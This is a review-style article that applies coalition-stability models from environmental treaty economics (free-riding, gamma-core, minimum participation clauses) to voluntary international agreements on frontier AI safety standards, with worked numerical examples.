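# Membership and stability of voluntary international agreements on frontier AI safety standards

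## How joining a voluntary AI safety agreement is modelled

A voluntary agreement on frontier AI safety is a pact in which states or AI developers agree to follow a shared safety standard when they build the most capable AI systems. No world authority can force anyone to join or comply, so if a few states or companies accept the standard, it is unclear who else will join and who will still be a member a few years later. Economists have studied the same question for pollution treaties since the early 1990s. They specify what each player gets by joining and by staying out, then look for a group of members that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

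### What the members would sign up to

Most proposals tie the standard to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and finds thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, the EU AI Act puts models above 10²⁵ FLOP in its "systemic risk" class, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting duty for models above 10²⁶. Compute is an attractive trigger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and so possibly more dangerous. The chips can also be counted, since they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model, so one draft treaty, by Miotti and Wasil, has its parties meet at least once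 a year to review the threshold.

The threshold also affects the number of players. The highest proposed threshold is ten thousand times the lowest, and far more developers train models above the lowest than above the highest.

Above the threshold, the first requirement is usually testing for dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking, deception or self-replication. Whether the developer may continue training the model or release it depends on the results. Scholefield and colleagues would add outside audits of models, information security and company governance, under a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. Other proposals slow scaling directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute that the parties raise in steps once they meet agreed conditions. Even a tight cap would only slow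 AI progress, since training data and algorithms would keep improving. At the strict end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft treaty language meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence.

Testing is the mildest of these, but nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. These limits matter for membership because a prospective member weighs the burden of the standard against the safety it brings.

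### Why the agreement must be self-enforcing

An agreement is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it even with no outside enforcer. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, which is also true of a treaty on AI.

A state can decline to sign an agreement, and it can usually leave later. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a party withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. These rules determine whether an exit is lawful, but they do not by themselves prevent a state from leaving. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from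 the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. North Korea has nuclear weapons nonetheless. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) cites Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States' exit from the Paris Agreement as evidence that leaving is a real possibility.

Finke imagines the NATO countries and China signing a limit on AI compute while some less capable states stay out. The great powers in this scenario have little material reason to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. Some proposals would change that by having signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any signatory could halt development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume it. An exit clause may help attract members, because governments whose view of AI risk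 could change quickly will prefer an agreement they can leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, which is about as long as the quickest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

Companies are in a similar position. A rival cannot go to court to enforce a company's public pledge to test models or slow down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement, even if it sincerely wants to. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that a company can slow only itself, so one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A government can bind the companies on its own territory by law, but the same problem then arises among governments. National rules can also be temporary. The 2023 US executive order on AI lasted only as long as the administration that issued it.

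### The two-stage game

The basic tool for analysing self-enforcement is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. There are two equilibria, one in which both friends go to the first shop and one in which both go to the second.

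The membership game has two stages. In the first, each of n players chooses whether to join the agreement, and k of them do. In the second, every player chooses how much restraint to exercise. The members choose as if they were a single player, maximising their total payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Players can predict the second-stage outcome for every possible k, and they decide whether to join on that basis.

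Write M(k) for the payoff of a member and O(k) for the payoff of an outsider when there are k members. An agreement of size k is stable if it passes two tests. Internal stability means that no member would gain by leaving:

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)

External stability means that no outsider would gain by joining:

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

A member of a k-member agreement that is considering leaving compares its current payoff with what an outsider would get if the agreement had k − 1 members, not with what outsiders get now, because its own exit would shrink the agreement. An indifferent player stays where it is, so ties count as stable.

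Grabisch and colleagues trace both conditions to d'Aspremont and co-authors, who introduced them in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels. Firms face much the same temptation, because a firm outside the cartel sells at the high price without limiting its own output.

Some invented payoffs for six players show how the tests work.

| Members, k | Payoff from staying, M(k) | Payoff from leaving, O(k − 1) | A member will |
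|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 9 | stay |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | leave |
| 6 | 14 | 16 | leave |

An agreement with four members is stable because no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. An outsider gets 12 by staying out and would get 11 as the fifth member. The external test at four members is the internal test at five with the inequality reversed, so finding a stable agreement means finding the size at which outsiders no longer gain by joining. If all six players joined, each would get 14, which is more than members (10) or outsiders (12) get when only four take part. But this full agreement fails the internal test, because any player could leave and get 16 while the other five carried on. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from other players' risk reduction without contributing to it.

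### What the baseline model assumes

How far the stable size falls short of n depends on the payoffs. The baseline model gives them a simple shape. Every unit of restraint benefits all players by the same amount (a linear shared benefit), and the cost to the player who exercises it rises with the square of the amount (a quadratic private cost). It also assumes the following:

- The players are identical, so only the number of members matters and never which ones they are.
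- Everything relevant is common knowledge: all players know the payoffs, and know that the others know them.
- There is a single agreement, with no rival clubs or regional pacts beside it.
- The game has one round. Nobody returns later to renegotiate, rejoin or retaliate.
- If a member leaves, the others stay together and merely re-optimise, meaning that they pick the level of restraint that is now best for the smaller group.

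The last assumption strongly affects the results. Grabisch and colleagues call the players in this set-up myopic because a member that considers leaving looks only at its own move and ignores whether others might follow it out. They attribute the small agreements typical of this literature entirely to the stability tests.

A further assumption, usually unstated, is that members do what they agreed to do. This is a tolerable simplification for pollution but more doubtful for AI, because a developer could train an AI system in secret. Most models of AI agreements therefore deal with cheating first, then membership.

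### From pollution to AI

The membership game used to model AI agreements is adapted, by analogy, from one about pollution. In the pollution version, a country benefits from its own emissions, which come with production, and suffers damage that depends on all countries' total emissions. The AI version looks similar, with the speed of AI development in place of emissions, revenue and technological lead in place of production, and the risk of a catastrophe in place of damage.

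AI Impacts (2016), a research group, made an early comparison of this sort, using a later classification by Barrett of goods that benefit the whole world. Climate protection depends on the total effort of all countries, while nuclear non-proliferation depends on each country's restraint. AI Impacts placed the restraint needed to keep any one country from seizing the benefits of superintelligence for itself in the same class as non-proliferation. It placed the technical problem of making such a system safe in a third class, because a single country's best effort might be enough to solve it. The AI problem therefore did not fit neatly into the same class as climate protection, for which the two-stage game was built. AI Impacts also noted that even an enforceable treaty would rely on countries being willing to join.

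Two differences from the standard pollution model seem especially important, and both appear in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model of two competing AI firms. First, the danger in this model depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the other firm's position does not add to it. Every tonne of carbon that a treaty avoids does some good whatever outsiders emit, but if AI risk follows the frontier, restraint by members achieves little once a capable outsider has overtaken them. Second, a firm earns less as its competitor becomes more capable, even without a disaster. The standard pollution model does not include this rivalry.

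These differences may affect the incentive to join in opposite ways. Rivalry makes staying outside more tempting, because the outsider gains a lead as well as some safety. But an outsider that takes the lead can no longer free-ride in the ordinary sense, because its own development now creates the danger.

Most formal work on AI agreements has only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that very few states have the computing infrastructure and talent to build superintelligence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also models two sides, which can keep an agreement or restart the race. The model closest to the membership game is probably the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), because it includes a decision to join. A leading country proposes a pause and a level of monitoring, and a following country accepts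 or refuses. If it refuses, both race, which is worth 1.0 to each in the worked example. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2. At the start of the pause, each country has to spend about 0.86 on monitoring to make cheating unattractive. That leaves each with 1.64, which is more than racing would give them, so both are willing to join.

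In the notation above, M(2) is 1.64 and O(1) is 1.0, so the agreement is internally stable at first. But installed compute keeps growing while the countries pause, so a secret programme would catch up faster and monitoring has to become more intense. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, and the agreement is no longer stable. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. Doubling the cost of monitoring, for example, rules out the agreement from the first day. The example is still a warning about one-round models, because a stable agreement becomes unstable without any visible change in either country's capabilities.

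A two-player model cannot represent free-riding on an agreement between others, because if one country refuses to join, there is no agreement to benefit from. Studying membership therefore requires at least three players, so that one can stay out while the other two restrain themselves.

Some models include more players but address other questions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a race among several AI labs with a common rule that binds all of them. In its calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent under the race and 4.1 percent under the common rule. Restraint by one lab alone achieves much less than the common rule. These figures suggest how much a full agreement might be worth, but not whether each lab would stay in it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows any number of participants and lets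 pairs of them make cooperative deals.

*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, informally models a single developer's decision. The developer joins and complies only if joining is better than staying out and following the rules is better than secretly breaking them. Membership becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity, and with the post's illustrative numbers, joining is better than staying out once coverage exceeds 36 percent. However, the model sets the payoff from staying out to zero at every level of coverage, so an outsider gains nothing from the restraint of others. This assumption rules out free-riding and may make a large agreement look easier than it is.

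No published model seems to apply internal and external stability to frontier AI with three or more players. Claims about how many players would join an agreement therefore depend on research into pollution agreements and on how similar AI safety agreements are to them.

There are four competing views on whether a voluntary agreement can attract members and last. The most pessimistic is that free-riding limits it to two or three members, the usual number in the early pollution models. The second, which dates to work by Chander and Tulkens in the 1990s, is that even an agreement everyone joins can last if each member expects its own exit to end the agreement. The third is that a large agreement must impose a loss on outsiders, for example by linking membership to trade or technology. The fourth, developed for AI by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues, is that a serious enough shared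 danger can give each player a selfish reason for restraint.

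## The view that only two or three members will stay

Grabisch and colleagues trace the argument for expecting small agreements to Barrett's 1994 paper and a 1993 paper by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco. The argument does not assume that governments cheat or act foolishly. The limit of two or three members follows from a few lines of algebra, which also show what would have to change for more players to join.

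### Where the number comes from

In the baseline model each player chooses an amount of safety effort, q. For an AI developer this could mean testing models, securing them against theft or postponing the next increase in scale. One unit of effort by any player is worth one unit to every player, and a player that makes q units of effort bears a cost of q²/2. If Q is the total effort of all n players, each gets

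Q − q²/2

An outsider considers only itself. Its next unit of effort brings it 1 and costs it q, so it stops at one unit. The members of an agreement count the benefit to all k of them. Another unit from any member is worth k to the group, so each member does k units. Total effort is therefore k² + n − k, and the payoffs of a member and an outsider are

M(k) = k²/2 + n − k

O(k) = k² + n − k − 1/2

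Suppose a member leaves. Its effort drops from k units to one, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. It also loses some safety. Its own lower effort costs it k − 1. Each of the k − 1 remaining members now has one fewer beneficiary to consider and does one unit less, which costs the leaver another k − 1. Its net gain from leaving is

O(k − 1) − M(k) = (k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

A member's net gain from leaving an agreement with k members is negative when k is two, zero when k is three and positive when k is larger. The saving from leaving grows with the square of k, while the lost safety grows only in proportion to k, so the incentive to leave is strongest in the agreements that would do the most good. The result does not depend on the total number of players.

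With ten players the payoffs are as follows.

| Members, k | Payoff from staying, M(k) | Payoff from leaving, O(k − 1) | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

Without an agreement, each player gets 9.5. If all ten joined, each would get 50, but a player that then left would get 81.5, because it would save 49.5 in costs and lose only 18 in safety. With three members, each member gets 11.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get 14, so none joins.

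A member of a three-member agreement is indifferent between staying and leaving. Because ties count as stable, an agreement of two also passes both stability tests. Karp and Simon (2012) assume in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that an indifferent player joins, which makes three the only stable size.

The three-member agreement raises the total payoff of the ten players from 95 to 143. Since a full agreement would raise it to 500, three members achieve about 12 percent of the possible gain. Karp and Simon's formula gives a share of 3 percent with twenty players and 45 percent with five. If only a handful of states can train frontier models, an agreement of three might include a good part of them, and the result is much less bleak than for a climate agreement among some 200 countries.

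If every unit of effort becomes ten times as valuable, members and outsiders all do ten times as much, but a member still gains by leaving any agreement with more than three members. In this model, persuading governments that AI is more dangerous than they thought would therefore make the three members work harder but would not bring in a fourth.

### Why dealing with each other for decades may not help

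One reply is that states deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a free-rider later. In the theory of repeated games, players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation in groups of any size by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone defects.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that in large groups the threat to suspend cooperation if a country defects is not credible. If one country in a hundred defected and the other 99 suspended their own efforts in response, all 99 would suffer. Since their diplomats can talk to each other, they would probably agree to carry on instead, and a country thinking of defecting can foresee this. A punishment deters only if the countries that have to carry it out would still want to do so when the time came. Barrett finds that this condition limits full cooperation to a small number of countries, even if they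 are extremely patient. The limit is the same as in the membership game if a country gains the same from others' cooperation whether or not it cooperates itself.

Barrett also argues that free-riding is a harder problem than non-compliance. The worst that members can do to a member that cheats is to act as they would if it had left. An agreement that can deter members from leaving can therefore also deter them from cheating, without further measures. But he assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. AI developers might hide their training runs, so his argument probably understates the difficulty of deterring cheating in an AI agreement.

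### Yes-or-no standards and the paradox of cooperation

In the baseline model, a player can choose any level of effort, but a safety standard is often more like a package that a developer adopts whole or not at all. Barrett's 1998 paper includes a model with this all-or-nothing choice, and Karp and Simon describe a version from his later work.

Adopting the standard costs the adopter c and gives every player, including the adopter, a benefit of b. Because b is smaller than c, nobody adopts alone. A group of k members adopts the standard if the benefit to each of them, kb, is at least c. The stable agreement is the smallest group that meets this condition.

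At that size, the agreement needs every member. If one leaves, the standard is no longer worth its cost to the others, so they drop it and the leaver gets nothing. In a larger agreement, the others would keep the standard, so a member that left would save c and lose only b. Agreements too small to adopt a standard can also pass the stability tests, but only because joining or leaving them changes nothing.

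Suppose there are ten players and adoption costs 10.

| Benefit of one adoption to each player, b | Stable number of members | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Total payoff | Total if all ten adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 100 | 500 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | none outside | 10 | 10 |

When each adoption does a lot of good, two of the ten potential members are enough to make the standard worthwhile, and the other eight can free-ride. No one can free-ride when each adoption barely helps, because the standard is then worthwhile only if all ten take part. The agreement with full membership therefore achieves the least. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, call this pattern the paradox of cooperation and attribute the name to Barrett's 1994 paper.

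In Barrett's own, more extreme example, with 150 countries, a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, all 150 join and each is better off by 1. He concludes that nearly universal cooperation is possible only when the world has little to gain from it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is less of an exception than its near-universal membership and the ban's large benefits suggest. Barrett points out that banning these chemicals was worth so much that every industrial country would have done it alone, so the treaty itself added little for those countries.

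Stable agreements can have more than two or three members. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that large agreements can be stable when countries are only weakly affected by each other's pollution. In Ulph's (2004) *Stable International Environmental Agreements with a Stock Pollutant, Uncertainty and Learning*, the stable number can be anything from two to all the countries, depending on the parameters. Agreements are still larger when less is at stake. An AI agreement may have fifty members because it requires very little of them, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of success.

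Lowering the cost of adopting safety standards can also shrink the agreement and reduce the total payoff. If the cost in the last row of the table is halved to 5, five members are enough, so five of the ten players leave, although the total payoff rises from 10 to 30. If the cost falls further, to 2, only two members remain and the total drops to 18. In this model, cheaper evaluations do not increase membership, though they would be welcome for other reasons.

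### How much depends on the cost of effort

The quadratic cost was chosen for convenience, so the limit of three members may come from that formula. Karp and Simon test this by examining an outsider's decision to join. In the baseline, a player that becomes the k-th member first raises its effort to the level of the existing members, for a net loss of (k − 2)²/2. All k members then respond to the larger membership by adding one unit of effort each, which gives the newcomer a net gain of 1/2. This gain at least offsets the loss for the second and third members, but not for any later one.

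The result depends on how marginal cost, the cost of the next unit of effort, rises. In the baseline it rises in a straight line. Karp and Simon prove that if it rises ever more steeply, at most two players stay. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, likewise gets stable agreements of two or three members from two common payoff functions. But if marginal cost flattens out beyond some level, an agreement of any size can be stable, even one that includes every player. Karp and Simon say they know of no earlier paper in this literature that allowed for such a cost curve.

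They think it is realistic because reducing pollution usually involves several technologies. A country can switch from coal to gas, which is fairly cheap and removes part of its emissions, or to solar power, which costs more and removes all of them. AI safety may offer a similar choice between mild and strict standards. Suppose adopting a mild standard costs a member 0.9 and gives every player 0.5, while adopting a strict one costs 4.95 and gives every player 1. Eight members would do best with the mild standard and nine with the strict one. Each of nine members gets 9 − 4.95 = 4.05. If one left, the other eight would fall back to the mild standard and it would get 4, so it stays and the agreement has nine members.

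But the margin is tiny. If the strict standard costs 5.2 instead, staying is worth 3.8 and the nine-member agreement is no longer stable. Karp and Simon acknowledge this sensitivity. A two-member agreement on the mild standard is stable in both cases, so the players might settle on it even when the larger agreement is possible.

In the baseline model, a full agreement of ten players is stable only if marginal cost rises 64 times more slowly beyond nine units of effort than before. Ten members would then do 73 units each, and if one left, the other nine would return to nine units each. A large agreement can survive under these conditions because one exit would undo most of what it achieves. Nobody has shown that the cost of AI safety behaves this way. It could, for instance if an expensive verification method made deep restraint cost little more than moderate restraint, but the free-riding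 view does not depend on such an unusual cost curve.

### Members that move first

In the baseline, members and outsiders choose their effort at the same time. In Barrett's 1994 simulations, the members commit first. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) reports that these simulations produced stable agreements of every size from two members to all the players.

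Moving first matters only if outsiders react to what members do. In the baseline, outsiders put in one unit of effort regardless. But if each addition to safety is worth less than the last, outsiders will cut their effort when members increase theirs. Economists call this leakage, and *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that it makes free-riding more tempting. Members that move first can benefit from this reaction by committing to somewhat less effort, because outsiders then make up part of the difference and membership becomes less of a sacrifice.

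Later work reversed most of this gain. As Eichner and Pethig recount, 2006 papers by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis and by Rubio and Ulph showed that the large agreements required members to cut their emissions to zero or below. If every country has to emit something, a stable agreement has at most four members. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, had already found that when there are at least five countries, two, three or four of them sign. They also found that members' welfare at the stable size is close to the lowest it could be at any size. AI safety effort has a limit comparable to zero emissions, because a developer can do no more than stop development.

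Diamantoudi and colleagues explain why the larger agreements achieve little. In their model, countries choose separately how much to emit and how much to spend on cleaning up. When cleaning up is cheap, outsiders react strongly to the members' choices, so moving first gives members a real advantage, and even an agreement that includes every country can be stable. But countries then also have good reason to clean up on their own, so the agreement changes little. When both the damage and the cost of avoiding it are high, as they say is the case for climate change today, moving first is not enough to attract many members.

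Finus doubts the assumption that members move first. It is unclear how they could commit to doing so, or why they should have this advantage over otherwise identical outsiders. A member is also assumed to lose the advantage as soon as it leaves. That seems particularly doubtful for AI, because a state with the most capable models would still have them after leaving.

Allowing for international trade gives a similarly disappointing result. Eichner and Pethig add world markets for fuel and consumer goods to a model in which members act before outsiders. Stable agreements can then be considerably larger than without trade, but however many countries join, total emissions are only slightly lower than with no agreement, because outsiders partly offset every cut by emitting more. Eichner and Pethig warn that this finding rests on numerical examples in a simple model. Outsiders could partly offset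 a cap on training compute in much the same way. If members bought fewer chips, prices might fall, and developers outside the agreement could afford more.

### Asking for less so that more will join

The models so far assume that members choose whatever is best for the group as a whole. Finus drops this assumption. His members take account of only a fraction α of the harm they do to one another, and they apply the same fraction whatever the number of members. In the baseline, each member then does αk units of effort instead of k, and it stays as long as

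α(2k − 1) − α²k²/2 ≥ 1/2

When α is 1, the rule gives the familiar limit of three members, and lower values allow more. The table applies the rule to the ten-player example.

| Agreement | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 10 | none | 9.5 | no |
| Three members, α = 1 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | yes |
| Five members, α = 0.65 | 3.25 | 21.25 | 16.0 | 20.8 | yes |
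| Ten members, α = 0.35 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 | none outside | yes |
| Ten members, α = 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | none outside | no |

At 35 percent of full ambition, all ten players stay and achieve about 48 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent for the ambitious agreement of three. Each also does slightly more than a member of the smaller agreement, because it has more partners to consider. The gain is far larger than anything members get from moving first, and it doesn't depend on an unusual cost function. Karp and Simon cite a 2008 paper by Finus and Maus, which similarly concluded that agreements with modest aims may succeed better than those that try to take full account of the damage.

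Finus also asks whether a small, ambitious agreement could become a broad, modest one. An outsider that already benefits from three members' efforts will join only if that leaves it better off, which requires total pollution to fall. In the example, α has to drop to about 0.65 before joining gives an outsider more than the 15.5 it gets by staying out. If new members join on these terms, everyone gains, including the original three.

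The weak point is the assumption that the members would leave the target alone. Once all ten had joined, they could agree to raise their effort from 3.5 units to 10, and each would get 50 instead of 28.9. Barrett considers it collectively irrational for governments to sign a treaty that does not maximise their joint payoff, so he expects them to raise the target, after which members would leave until three remained. Finus replies that many actual treaties require equal percentage cuts from everyone or no cuts at all. The Helsinki Protocol, for example, required a 30 percent reduction in sulphur emissions, although the cost differed from country to country. Such treaties suggest that governments can accept targets well below the level that would maximise their joint payoff, even if only because they cannot agree on anything stricter.

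For AI, requiring tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release would probably be a modest target, and a tight cap on training compute would be an ambitious one. If the parties to Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty tightened the compute threshold at each yearly review, an agreement that began with a modest target and many members could become too demanding for some to stay.

### How far the result carries over to AI

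An outsider in AI may take customers from the members or gain a military advantage over them, and even a little of this rivalry lowers the baseline prediction of two or three members. In a three-member agreement, each member does equally well by staying or leaving, so any loss from falling behind outsiders will break it up. In the ten-player example, a member of a two-member agreement gets 10 and would get 9.5 without the agreement. If it loses more than 0.5 in business or security by being more careful than the eight outsiders, it leaves too, and no agreement remains.

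A developer's own exposure to accidents leads it to put more effort into safety, but it does not increase membership. Suppose each unit of safety effort gives the developer making it an extra benefit h, because its own systems and reputation suffer first when its model fails. Outsiders then do 1 + h units instead of one, and members do k + h instead of k, so everyone is safer. But the gain from leaving is still (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, so the stable number of members is still two or three.

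With a yes-or-no standard, exposure can even reduce membership. The private benefit lowers the effective cost of adoption from c to c − h, so the standard becomes worthwhile with fewer members. If c is 10 and b is 1.1, raising h from 0 to 5 cuts the stable agreement from ten members to five. Once h exceeds 8.9, every developer adopts the standard on its own and the agreement is unnecessary. The awkward cases for a voluntary AI agreement lie in between, where accidents hurt a developer enough to concern it but not enough to make it adopt the standard alone.

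The baseline also adds up the efforts of all players. This suits safety research or testing methods, which others can use no matter who paid for them. It suits a limit on the speed of development less well if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead. Safety then depends more on who the members are than on how many there are.

Barrett warned against applying his theory of agreements between states to firms. If firms are allowed to cooperate, they can sign a contract and enforce it in court, so their agreement does not have to be self-enforcing. If they are not, they may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes it less plausible that they would find the best joint plan. Competition law might forbid rival AI developers from agreeing to slow down together. The assumption that members act as a single player is therefore easier to defend for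 a treaty among governments than for a pledge among companies.

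## The view that a large agreement lasts if one exit ends it

In the ten-player example, a player gains by leaving a full agreement because the other nine keep cooperating. The leaver gets 81.5 instead of 50. If its exit ended the agreement, it would get 9.5, so nobody would leave. Several economists argue that an exit would end the agreement, or that governments can write a treaty so that it does. It is hard to explain why the other nine would give up an agreement that still gives each of them 41.5.

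### The gamma-core

In the membership game, separate players each decide whether to join. Cooperative game theory starts instead with a group that has already formed. The core is the set of ways to divide the group's gains that no player or subgroup could improve on by breaking away. With pollution, what a breakaway group can get depends on how everyone else reacts, so the core is undefined until the theorist specifies that reaction. *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Tulkens and Chander, 1997) assumes that the remaining players would stop cooperating and each do what was best for itself. The core under this assumption is called the gamma-core.

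A treaty in the gamma-core sets an efficient level of emissions for each country and may include payments between countries. In the version its inventors favour, countries get back what they spend on cutting emissions, and each contributes in proportion to the harm that extra pollution would do to it. The players in the ten-player case are identical, so they need no payments. A player who left alone would get 9.5, and members of the most successful breakaway group, which has nine players, would get 41.5 each. Both are less than the 50 each player gets under the full agreement, so the full agreement is in the gamma-core. *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game with externalities* (2001) shows that the gamma-core is never empty under standard assumptions about costs and damages.

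Barrett does not find this threat credible either, and in the example each of the nine would lose 32 by carrying it out. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, replied that the threat's credibility depends on who leaves. The others may well tolerate the exit of an unimportant country. But if the leaver has a lot of pollution to cut, or pays a large share of the costs, they do better to keep it in by threatening to break up the agreement. The threat is also mild, since the others would not pollute more than usual to punish the leaver.

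The reply makes most sense if the break-up is temporary. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, assumes that groups can merge and split freely and that they care about the final outcome, not what they receive before it. Nine such players might accept 9.5 for a while if doing so brought the tenth back and restored their 50.

### When it pays to wait for a missing player

*A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) provides a way to work out how long the nine would be willing to wait. In its model, countries negotiate in every period until some of them sign an agreement, which binds them permanently. If an expected member stays out, the others can sign without it or wait for the next round.

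Let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, so that patient players have a δ close to 1. In the ten-player example, nine players that sign at once get 41.5 in every period. If they wait, they get 9.5 in this period and 50 in every later one. Waiting is better if

9.5(1 − δ) + 50δ > 41.5

which means that δ must be above 0.79. The player that stayed out then gains nothing by it, because it has only delayed the agreement and lost 40.5 in the meantime. For n players the condition becomes δ > ((n − 2)/(n − 1))².

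| Players, n | Payoff with no agreement | Payoff if one is missing | Payoff in a full agreement | δ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9 | 12.5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 41.5 | 50 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 199.5 | 19,801.5 | 20,000 | 0.99 |

If one of three players leaves, the other two lose little by waiting for it to return and gain a good deal if it does. A single absence hardly matters among 200 players, so only very patient ones would suspend the agreement over it. This fits Chander and Tulkens's point about the importance of the leaver. It also suggests that a threat to end the agreement over one exit is more credible among a few AI powers than among all the parties to a climate treaty.

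Kováč and Schmidt also apply the idea to a yes-or-no standard, which costs each adopter c and gives every player b. When players can wait, any size k can be stable if

c/b ≤ k < c/b + 1/(1 − δ)

Repeated negotiation makes a large agreement possible but does not make one likely. In the earlier case, where c is 10 and b is 3, one round of negotiation produced an agreement of four. With repeated negotiation and a δ of 0.9, any size from four to ten is possible, depending on what the players expect. Ten players that expect a full agreement next year will not settle for nine members today, but four players that expect only a four-member agreement next year gain nothing by waiting.

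Because the model assumes that a signed agreement is binding, it is better at explaining why countries join than why they stay. Kováč and Schmidt argue that members would not want to dissolve the agreement anyway if the same countries would then have to form the next one after a delay. They also warn that results like this are sensitive to details, such as whether countries can sign a short-term agreement while they wait. In a related model by Karp and Sakamoto (2021), which Kováč and Schmidt discuss, members decide in each period whether to keep or dissolve their agreement, and chance determines which stable agreement replaces a dissolved one. A series of short agreements can then lead to one that lasts indefinitely.

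In Battaglini and Harstad's (2016) model, countries can negotiate how long the agreement will run but not how much each must invest in clean technology. A country that has invested heavily can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it at the next negotiation, so short agreements discourage investment. Kováč and Schmidt report that this combination can support large agreements, but only under those conditions.

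### Punishments that nobody wants to call off

Waiting for a missing player works because those who wait end up better off, so they have no reason to stop waiting. Economists call a punishment with this property renegotiation-proof. This condition led Barrett to expect full cooperation only in small groups.

A workable punishment is possible in the ten-player example. Suppose a player that defects from the full agreement can return only by making 18 units of effort in the next period, while the other nine make five each. The nine get 50.5 each in that period, slightly more than under the full agreement, so they have no reason to waive the punishment. The defector gets −99 in that period. If it refuses, the nine stay at five units and it gets 45.5 in every period, so it accepts the punishment if δ is at least 0.97.

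The returning player has to do more than the agreement normally requires. If nobody can exceed the usual ten units, the nine punishers cannot hold a defector below 50 without making at least one of themselves worse off than before. An AI agreement that already required a complete halt would have this problem, because a developer that had broken it could not make amends by doing more than stopping. It might have to compensate the others in another way, such as by giving them access to the models it had trained.

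### Writing the threat into the treaty

A minimum participation clause states how many players, or which ones, must join before the agreement binds anyone. Almost all international environmental agreements have one, according to *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015). If the clause in the ten-player example requires all ten, each player chooses between 50 and 9.5, so all of them join. Any threshold from three to nine is also met exactly. With a threshold of seven, for instance, seven players join because the agreement would fail without any one of them, and the other three stay out because it takes effect without them.

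The players still have to agree on the threshold. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) adds a stage at the start of the game in which the players choose it. The resulting agreement includes only some of the countries, and the clause determines its size. In a 2003 version of the paper, Carraro and colleagues use this to explain why governments that do not intend to sign a treaty often support a participation threshold. In the ten-player example, a player that expects to stay out gets 15.5 if an ordinary three-member agreement forms and 81.5 if the clause requires nine members.

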